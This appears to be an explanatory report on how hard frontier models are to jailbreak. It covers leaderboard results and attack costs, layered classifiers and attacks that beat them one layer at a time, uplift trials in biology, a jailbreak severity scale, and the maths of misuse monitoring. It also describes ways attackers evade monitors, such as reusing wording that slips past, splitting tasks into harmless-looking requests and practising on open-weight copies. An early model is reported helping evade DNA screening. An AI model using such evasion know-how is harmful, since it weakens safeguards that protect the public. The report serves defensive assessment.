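FAR.AI measures the difficulty in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four developers in summer 2026. They split known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 67 components that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

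The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of a domain's requests.

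Automated graders judged the answers. On a sample of 600 that people had also labelled, the graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The results are therefore more likely to omit real universal jailbreaks than to include false ones.

| Model | Requests answered with no jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
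|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 |

For the first column, the researchers asked each question ten times in plain words and counted it as answered if any reply gave real help. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol score the same on this measure, but the researchers found 249 universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and none of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably the clearest demonstration so far that models with the same refusal rate on direct requests can differ greatly in worst-case resistance.

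Expertise made the weaker models far easier to break. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert had mainly kept the components that tend to work, without tailoring the combinations to any model. Both sets had their highest success rates in the same domains, so the expert was making better use of weaknesses that random search had also found.

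### What the dollar figures mean

The headline cost is the amount the researchers spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. It comes to $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone.

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, but has to make sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled a person who goes through the combinations in random order, checks each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is

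cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (n/W) × r

where c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the first check, n is the number of combinations, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. The factor r corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises if they are variations on one idea, because an attacker has to search longer to hit on a single idea than on any of several.

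On this measure, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs from $102 for chemical threats to $206 for cyber, and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs from $307 to $581. But for biology, random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5 either. The launch statement overstates the findings by describing $58 as enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain.

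If the search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous cost. The researchers then replace W with 3, by the same reasoning that turns n failed attempts into a bound of 3/n, and report a cost above $14,200. They do this for all 12 pairs of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. This bound is best read as the limit of the search, because a model that would cost $20,000 to break and one that nobody could break would both appear as "over $14,200".

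The range from $24 to over $14,000 therefore combines an average with a lower bound from a different calculation. The modelled costs alone range from $102 to over $14,200, which is still more than a hundredfold difference. When the researchers varied the cost model's assumptions, the dollar amounts changed, but Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, Gemini 3.1 Pro came next, and the other two stayed out of reach.

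These figures include only the cost of using the models. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the cost of a closed account or a police investigation, so they shouldn't be read as market prices. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Jailbreaks can make answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 on a hard science test under two attacks, its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

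The most important limitation is that none of the attacks adapted to the target. The researchers left out adaptive methods because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leaderboard is therefore a very large fixed test, with the same weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed in other fixed tests.

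### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with the five kinds of threat. FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the test. A model that fails is open to attacks that competitors already block. FAR.AI recommends defences that other developers already use, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and activations and filtering requests and answers separately.

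The standard is therefore most informative about the models that fail it. It also gives their developers something specific to fix, though the fixes can be partial, as they were for Grok. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 did no better or did worse. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had no universal jailbreaks in the test either. Newer versions of all four flagships have come out since, so the figures describe the summer of 2026.

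### Attacks on conversations and layers

Researchers at Cisco used attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported in July that they had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the restrictions. The article's headline gives attack success rates of up to 88%, but that matches the highest rate among all 15 models in Cisco's own study, so it isn't necessarily the rate for these three chatbots. Getting some information about biological weapons is also much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

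Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. But layers can look stronger than they are. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) placed classifiers before and after a small open-weight model and set them to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which would be far too many for most commercial services. A standard attack failed on all of the catastrophic requests tested, but an attack that dealt with the layers one at a time succeeded on 71% of them. When the researchers developed that attack on a different system and never tried it on the target beforehand, it still succeeded on 33%.

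Suppose that each of three layers independently lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who has to get past all three at once, without knowing which layer blocked a failed attempt, needs about a million attempts on average. An attacker who can work on each layer separately needs about 300, because the attempts for each layer are added rather than multiplied. Developers therefore have good reason to hide which layer blocked a request. The 71% figure itself doesn't carry over to commercial systems, which use stronger classifiers and can ban the attacker.

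Layers also help only if each one works. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost no requests to help evade DNA screening. It would have been a capable assistant, since SecureBio reports that a version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test. The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but SecureBio warns that the same help might work for the dangerous one. OpenAI provided a correction on 6 November, a week after SecureBio reported the problem and 11 days before the public release. SecureBio adds that an attacker might not need a jailbreak to avoid the classifiers, because developers may disable them for trusted customers.

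### When testers find no universal jailbreak

Developers now often report that testers found no universal jailbreak. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted in 2026 that Anthropic was still saying this about Claude Mythos. The meaning of such a report depends first on how "universal" is defined. In the tests of Anthropic's classifiers, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight or ten questions, while FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of 72 requests. A method that gets answers to seven of eight questions fails the stricter definition but would meet FAR.AI's if it did as well on FAR.AI's requests. The one serious jailbreak of Anthropic's production classifiers got answers to at least six of eight questions, so it might have counted as universal under a different definition.

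Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than one per 580 hours. Those 580 hours are about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, or one week for a team of 14. That's a real obstacle for a lone amateur, but a criminal group or a government could put in that much time.

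Even that bound applies only to people like the testers. Twice, Constitutional Classifiers withstood one group of attackers and then failed against another. The prototype survived more than 3,000 hours of paid attacks, but a more practical version was then broken in a public challenge of similar length. Later, participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage system, but experts with automated tools found several.

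A clean result is still useful because it shows that common public attacks don't work unmodified, which protects against people who can only copy what others have posted. It also distinguishes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from two competitors that anyone with the right software could break for a few hundred dollars. But it is much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. By December 2025, AISI had found one in every system it had tested, so a clean result most likely means that the testers stopped too soon.

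## How much help does a catastrophe need?

The claim that one success is enough is ambiguous, because a success could be one forbidden answer, a reusable method for getting such answers, or a completed attack. A completed attack is enough by definition. Whether an answer or a method is enough depends on how much of the remaining work the attacker can do without the model.

An attacker with a universal jailbreak would still have a lot of work to do. The four people who got all eight answers in the public challenge against Anthropic's classifiers did more than run the same prompt eight times. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the last question took them at least three hours of active work after they had answered the other seven, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader. A real attacker would also have to find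 materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and avoid the police.

### Anthropic's biological threat model

Anthropic wrote the 2025 report to justify its ASL-3 safeguards, which are for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After consulting SecureBio, Deloitte and others, the company pictured a non-expert who works on a weapon for weeks or months and needs dozens of answers.

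Such a person needs a universal jailbreak that keeps the model's answers detailed and correct, which Anthropic calls "highly effective." The company worried most about jailbreaks of this kind that anybody could find with an internet search, because many already existed for models without classifiers.

Anthropic acknowledges a gap in this threat model, which is that someone might get a good plan from the model in a single session and then spend months carrying it out alone. The company considered this less likely and left it out of its main analysis, but it admits that its safeguards give less assurance against threats that need little guidance. It said it aimed to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm, and it did not promise to block every route. It wrote that nobody could yet quantify the risk with confidence.

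### Threats by number of queries

Greenblatt's 2024 proposal made a similar assumption but put the number higher, at hundreds of queries at least and possibly thousands. He reasoned that amateurs would keep getting stuck and would need the model's help with each obstacle. In a footnote, he acknowledged that 1 to 30 queries might be dangerous if a model could supply an exceptionally good idea or point to exactly the right source. He doubted that this would help much, but thought the disagreement might depend on whether it would. His plan to catch attackers through monitoring depends on their needing the larger number of queries.

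Greenblatt treated cybercrime differently. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that is no better than they are does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. He suggested that a developer who wanted to keep the damage below $100 million might only need to keep the number of cybercrime queries below 100,000, which implies average damage of about $1,000 per query. When harm grows with volume like this, the average success rate is a reasonable guide to the total harm.

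Average jailbreak resistance is a poor guide to risk when a single output could be severe. Anthropic gives the example of a critical, hard-to-find and previously unknown flaw in software that many organisations use. An attacker who got that from a model might not need the jailbreak to work again.

| Threat | Help needed from the model | Jailbreak that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs making a biological weapon (Anthropic, 2025) | Dozens of queries over weeks or months | A universal one that keeps answers accurate |
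| The same (Greenblatt, 2024) | Hundreds of queries, possibly thousands | A universal one that also escapes monitoring |
| The same, if a very good idea is enough (Greenblatt's alternative) | 1 to 30 queries | Possibly a narrow one |
| Large-scale cybercrime (Greenblatt, 2024) | About 100,000 queries for $100 million of damage | A cheap one that works repeatedly |
| An unknown flaw in widely used software (Anthropic, 2026) | Possibly one answer | A narrow or unreliable one |

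The numbers in the middle column are all judgements, made when a query usually meant a question and an answer. A model that works for hours on one instruction can do far more per query, so these numbers probably overstate how many queries an attacker would need today.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide a rare measurement of how many questions an amateur asks. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the 37 sessions that a typical participant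 attended. That is within Greenblatt's range and well above Anthropic's figure of dozens.

All those prompts made little difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI users were still ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But heavier users of AI did no better on that task than lighter ones, so the number of queries is at best a rough measure of how much help someone has received.

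So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is better evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models than against a modest one.

It also leaves open why the novices failed. A common explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice also contributed. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 of the AI users as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered several pieces and then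 used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the lab work with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

That is a success rate of 41% for the manual part of the task. This may overestimate the rate for everyone, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, choosing the DNA was a problem a model could have solved on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models could well show more uplift.

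Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak barrier because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. People with those skills might also gain more from AI than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience affected how much participants benefited from AI, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on work.

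### Uplift at the computer

AI helps novices much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

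The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so any uplift figure for 2025 depends partly on how well people used AI at the time. Uplift could rise as people get more practice, or as models need less direction. The safeguards seem to have been little obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

Trials that ask people to plan an attack fall in between. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published studies. Two from 2024 found no significant uplift. A later one found that access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53 and access to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, the only laboratory studies in the comparison had eight and ten participants.

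The risk of catastrophe also need not rise by the same factor as uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely. A smaller increase makes sense, since a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that prevent such outbreaks. But doubling the chance of a pandemic would still be an enormous harm.

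### Are jailbroken answers worse?

The participants in the laboratory trial didn't need a jailbreak. Someone attacking a protected model does, and the jailbreak itself may damage the answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this effect and found a way to measure it. Checking whether a model's instructions for a bomb are correct is difficult, so they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology that have known answers. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the originals:

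jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks that were about equally good at getting past refusals. Some barely lowered accuracy, while those that heavily reworded the request cut it by as much as 92% in mathematics.

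Anthropic relied partly on this effect in 2025. In seven of the eight questions in its public challenge, the successful jailbreaks produced less detail on average than an unprotected model did, although contestants had no reason to keep improving an answer once it passed. It also ran a trial in which 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with an expert-written jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the others. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with the internet, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems. Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks reduce a model's usefulness this much.

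A year later, Anthropic researchers advised developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology and science questions. On average, the jailbreaks cut accuracy by 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and by 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, when it was allowed to reason at length. More capable models are better at working through the convoluted instructions that many jailbreaks contain. An attacker would also choose a better jailbreak than the average one. With the automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. On a small set of harmful biology prompts, the same technique evaded Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time.

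Small losses in accuracy can still compound over a long project. Suppose the project needs ten correct answers, and the attacker can't check or repeat any of them. If errors are independent, a jailbreak that cuts accuracy by 33.1% multiplies the chance of getting all ten right by 0.669^10, or about 0.02. A 7.7% cut multiplies it by 0.45, and a 2% cut by 0.82. So the loss in accuracy would have ruined this attacker's chances with a weak model, but it hardly protects a strong model from the best known technique.

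These figures may understate the tax. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that require reasoning than on those that require recall, and in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out by itself, the average loss was 40%. But Zhu and colleagues cautiously conclude that a risk assessment should not discount a jailbroken model's usefulness without testing that model, jailbreak and task together.

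### When models know more than experts

Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, agreed with Greenblatt in 2024 that layered defences were the best answer for the near future, but he disagreed about models that surpass human experts. He argued that an amateur needs a long series of answers from a model that only replaces a human adviser. A model that knew more than any adviser might make substantial progress on a weapon from one broad request, so a handful of queries that got past the defences could be dangerous.

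Gleave thought that such a model would also attract more capable attackers. A government has little reason to break into a model no better than the scientists it can hire, but it might want to break into a better one. Developers would then face more skilled attackers and could tolerate fewer failures. Gleave doubted that layered defences could hold out indefinitely under those conditions, and suspected that developers would have to find a more principled approach to security or refrain from training such models.

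Greenblatt accepted the reasoning but questioned the timing. He replied that by then AI might already have changed the world so radically, for example by making all human labour obsolete, that people would no longer have to solve the problem themselves. The main exception he could imagine was a system that designs drugs, viruses or proteins and does most of the work from start to finish. He hoped such a system would be specialised enough for a person to screen every request, but he still found the prospect frightening.

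Gleave's condition has since come partly true, and human labour is not obsolete. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and evading DNA-order screening. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Fable 5 is also a general-purpose product with many public users, so having a person screen every request, as Greenblatt hoped, isn't practical.

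Designing a weapon in one reply is much harder than beating the median expert on a defined task, and neither source measured whether a handful of answers would be enough. So Greenblatt's larger number remains plausible for amateurs, but the case for it is weaker than in 2024.

There is some evidence for Gleave's point about governments too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that five of the cases could have supported the development of biological weapons, and two of those involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent. Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign of an imminent attack, but it concluded that significant research with potential for misuse is associated with "state actors of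 concern" who routinely evade its access controls. States are therefore already interested, whether or not they want anything their own scientists couldn't provide.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

If jailbreaks differ this much in what they give an attacker, developers and governments need a way to say how serious a particular one is. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after a dispute over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

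- Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or for a large acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
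- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum of the scores determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or public it is. The capability gain is lower if a jailbroken model lists many supposed flaws and only an expert could tell which are real, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

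Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it: one output is severe enough to demand a response, no fix is available in the near term, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses. The first reason covers the unknown flaw in widely used software. A technique that found just one such flaw would score zero for breadth, so the formula alone might rate it too low. Assessors must judge whether that one answer is enough to raise the level.

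Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can, and the jailbreak is rated severe. In another, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three examples, and the ratings differ because the available alternatives have changed.

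### Disputes over the baseline

The scale therefore depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. The draft mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could include other companies' AI models. Anthropic already considers what rival models can do when it decides what Fable 5 should block. It argues that if many available models can find a flaw, defenders benefit if Fable can find and fix it too. But if assessors count rival models, one developer's weak safeguards lower the official severity of jailbreaks of every other developer's models.

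The date of the baseline matters just as much. Anthropic's ASL-3 report defined harm relative to a world where attackers had only the sorts of tools available in 2023. The CJS scale uses the tools available at the time of assessment. With a moving baseline, models that each add a little to the last could all receive low scores even if their combined effect since 2023 was large. A fixed baseline would count that combined effect, but also help that attackers can now get elsewhere, which blocking one more model would not prevent.

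The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus. The developer, Reflection, gave one group its Beam model and the comparison group Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, instead of the internet alone. This is a sensible way to estimate what releasing Beam would add, but it can't show how much the two models together have added to what a novice could do before either existed.

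The choice of attacker also affects the result. The capability-gain axis measures whether a jailbreak helps experts and "not only novices", so one that brings a beginner up to the level of an ordinary hacker would score low on it. In Anthropic's biological threat model, however, the main danger is giving beginners abilities that experts already have.

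## Can monitoring catch an attacker in time?

Greenblatt's plan relies on the developer having to notice only one of the many queries an attacker needs. He set it out in full in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The developer would first remove virology and related subjects from the main model's training data. Customers who needed help with biology would use a separate service, which would require something like a passport and might cost five times as much. The automated monitors and expert reviewers would watch this service, and the developer would ban users for attempted jailbreaks as well as for weapons queries.

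Greenblatt supposed that the developer could afford to have people read 0.1% of all queries. Almost all queries are innocent, so this means accepting a false positive rate of about 0.1%. He also supposed that the monitors would flag only 5% of a competent attacker's queries at that rate, and that the attacker would need 100 queries. If detections are independent, the chance of catching the attacker is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, by the same formula used for repeated jailbreak attempts.

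Repetition helps the defender here. A monitor that missed 95% of harmful queries would do terribly in an ordinary test of single queries, but on these assumptions it would still catch all but about six in 1,000 attackers.

Monitoring wouldn't catch an attacker immediately. The chance of detection passes 50% at the fourteenth query, and the average attacker gets about 19 answers before being detected. Reviewers also take time, so someone with a prepared list of questions might finish before anyone reads a flagged query. Greenblatt therefore suggested pausing users who had many queries waiting for review.

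### Changing the assumptions

The 99.4% depends heavily on both of Greenblatt's numbers. The table shows the chance of catching an attacker for other values.

| Chance of detecting each query | 10 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries | 850 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 99.98% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% | Over 99.99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

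The last column uses the average number of prompts that novices with AI sent in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Even 1% detection is almost certain to catch an attacker who needs that many prompts. But 5% detection will miss an attacker who needs ten very good answers more often than it catches them. The top row describes a monitor that flags attackers at its false positive rate of 0.1%, so it does not distinguish them from other users.

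The detection rate also has to account for human mistakes. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful queries that the monitors send them, a 5% detection rate falls to 2.5%, and the chance of catching the attacker within 100 queries falls to 92%.

Having more attackers also raises the chance that at least one escapes detection. If 200 people independently make 100 queries each, that chance is about 70%. Greenblatt raised this objection himself and proposed a rule to address it. Once the FBI had more than three open investigations into weapon attempts involving the developer's models, the developer would have to shut the service down or make the monitoring much more reliable.

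If the attackers come one at a time, there is a 2.3% chance that any of them escapes before the developer catches the fourth. In an earlier version of the argument, Greenblatt suggested that the developer should then make failure five times less likely. A small increase in the detection rate, from 5% to 6.5% per query, would be enough and would cut the 70% to about 21%. However, the rule counts only the attackers the developer catches, so it would not reveal a method that evades the monitors completely.

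### When one method evades the monitors every time

The calculations so far have treated each query as an independent chance of detection. But an attacker who finds a wording that gets past the monitors will use it again. The three cases below all have an average detection rate of 5% per query.

| How the 5% average arises | Caught after 1 query | Caught after 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Every query by every attacker has a 5% chance of detection | 5% | 99.4% |
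| Half of attackers face a 10% chance on every query, the rest none | 5% | 50% |
| 5% of attackers set off the monitors every time, the rest never | 5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, 99 extra queries don't improve the developer's chance of catching the attacker. A test that reports only the average detection rate can't distinguish between these cases, so testers need to follow individual attackers through a series of queries. Greenblatt proposed a similar test in which, before launch, a team of biologists and language-model experts would try to make about 50 varied weapons queries without a very high chance of getting caught. Several other teams would repeat the exercise.

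He had two main reasons for thinking that attackers would rarely find a method that always worked. One was that the monitors could differ from each other. They could use different underlying models, including one less capable than the model they protect, and different training examples. Some would read only the question or only the answer, and others would read a randomly paraphrased or shortened version. An attacker would have to get past all of them. Hiding text from a monitor makes it harder to attack but also worse at its job, which limits how much the developer can hide.

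His other reason was that attackers couldn't practise on the real system without risking a ban, and the identity check would make it hard to open another account. They could still practise on a copy built from open-weight models. McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack shows that this can work, and Greenblatt wanted the test teams to try it.

Current safeguards also give attackers more feedback than Greenblatt's plan would. When a classifier blocks a request immediately, the user doesn't get that answer but does learn that the wording failed. Greenblatt acknowledged this drawback when he suggested refusing moderately suspicious queries, and thought the developer could try to detect and ban people who were experimenting.

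### O'Gara's reply

O'Gara liked the plan but objected that attackers can fool the monitors too, so the less robust the monitors are, the more the plan costs or the less it catches. Only human review of every query would avoid the problem entirely, and he estimated how much that would cost.

He assumed that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who pays $20 a month, makes 300 queries a month, and that a person needs 15 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take 75 minutes, which would cost $6.25 per subscriber at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75, nearly the whole subscription, at $15 an hour. For a service the size of Google Search, with about three trillion searches a year, he put the cost at $30 billion, or roughly two thirds of his estimate of that business's profit. He thought a safety-minded company might pay this, but many others would refuse.

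Automated monitors that could safely discard 99% of queries would cut the cost by 99%. O'Gara doubted that they could do so safely, because published attacks often defeated detection systems in 50% or even 100% of attempts. Greenblatt replied that this was the wrong comparison, because he needed the monitors to catch only 5% of harmful queries. He also expected that the attackers in those studies had been able to practise and had not faced a varied set of monitors.

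O'Gara then accepted that a model of the time, such as Claude 2, could probably detect 5% of dangerous queries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. He still thought new attacks, or models that accept images, might make the task much harder, and he noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how long 5% detection would remain achievable against a competent attacker.

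O'Gara's cost estimates cover only a quick glance at each query, and careful review is much more expensive. If an expert who earns $100 an hour spent ten minutes on each flagged query, reviewing 0.1% of a subscriber's 300 monthly queries would cost $5 a month, almost as much as O'Gara's lowest estimate for reading all of them. Greenblatt meant the higher price of the biology service to cover costs like these.

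Some evidence suggests that a separate monitor can catch attacks that have beaten the other safeguards. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe of a model's activations during long working sessions. The researchers replayed attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had used to get past the safeguards of Reflection's Beam model, and the probe caught most of them. This is encouraging for Greenblatt's plan, which fails only if the same attack defeats both the model and the monitors. But the recorded attacks targeted only Beam's existing safeguards, and an attacker who was also trying to evade the probe might do better.

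### Do different monitors make the same mistakes?

Variety helps only if the monitors miss different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that receive the same input. If they miss a share m₁ and m₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0), and 10% if their mistakes are identical (ρ = 1).

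Language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges label the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two judges. With that correlation, 4.5% of attacks would get past both of the monitors above, more than four times as many as if the monitors' errors were independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected total of less than one if their errors had been independent. Together, the nine judges provided about as much statistical information as 2.2 independent judges.

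Buying monitors from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different developers and had different designs. Neither study tested misuse monitors, which might behave differently. Still, both results favour Greenblatt's more unusual suggestions, such as hiding part of the text from some monitors, over adding another good model.

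Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers of safeguards around small open-weight models from 2023. One layer, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, provided nearly all the protection. It cut the success rate of an automated attack from 74% to 3%, although a different kind of attack succeeded against it 19% of the time. The researchers then removed that layer and attacked the other six together. Each layer's separate results implied that 47% of requests would get through all six, but 57% did. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so the other five helped less than half as much as expected.

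A fixed test would have misled here too. One of the six layers was a probe that blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests, but none after the automated attack reworded them. An attacker facing that probe would be in the bottom row of the second table, where sending more queries adds no risk. But these attackers had full knowledge of the defences and could search freely, which Greenblatt's bans are supposed to prevent.

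### Tasks divided into harmless-looking requests

An attacker can also avoid making any harmful query. Many dangerous tasks consist of parts that people ask about for ordinary reasons, so an attacker can request the parts separately and combine the answers elsewhere. A monitor that checks one query at a time then has little to detect, and its detection rate falls towards its false positive rate. In the first table, this is a move from the 5% row towards the 0.1% row, where 100 queries give only a 10% chance of detection.

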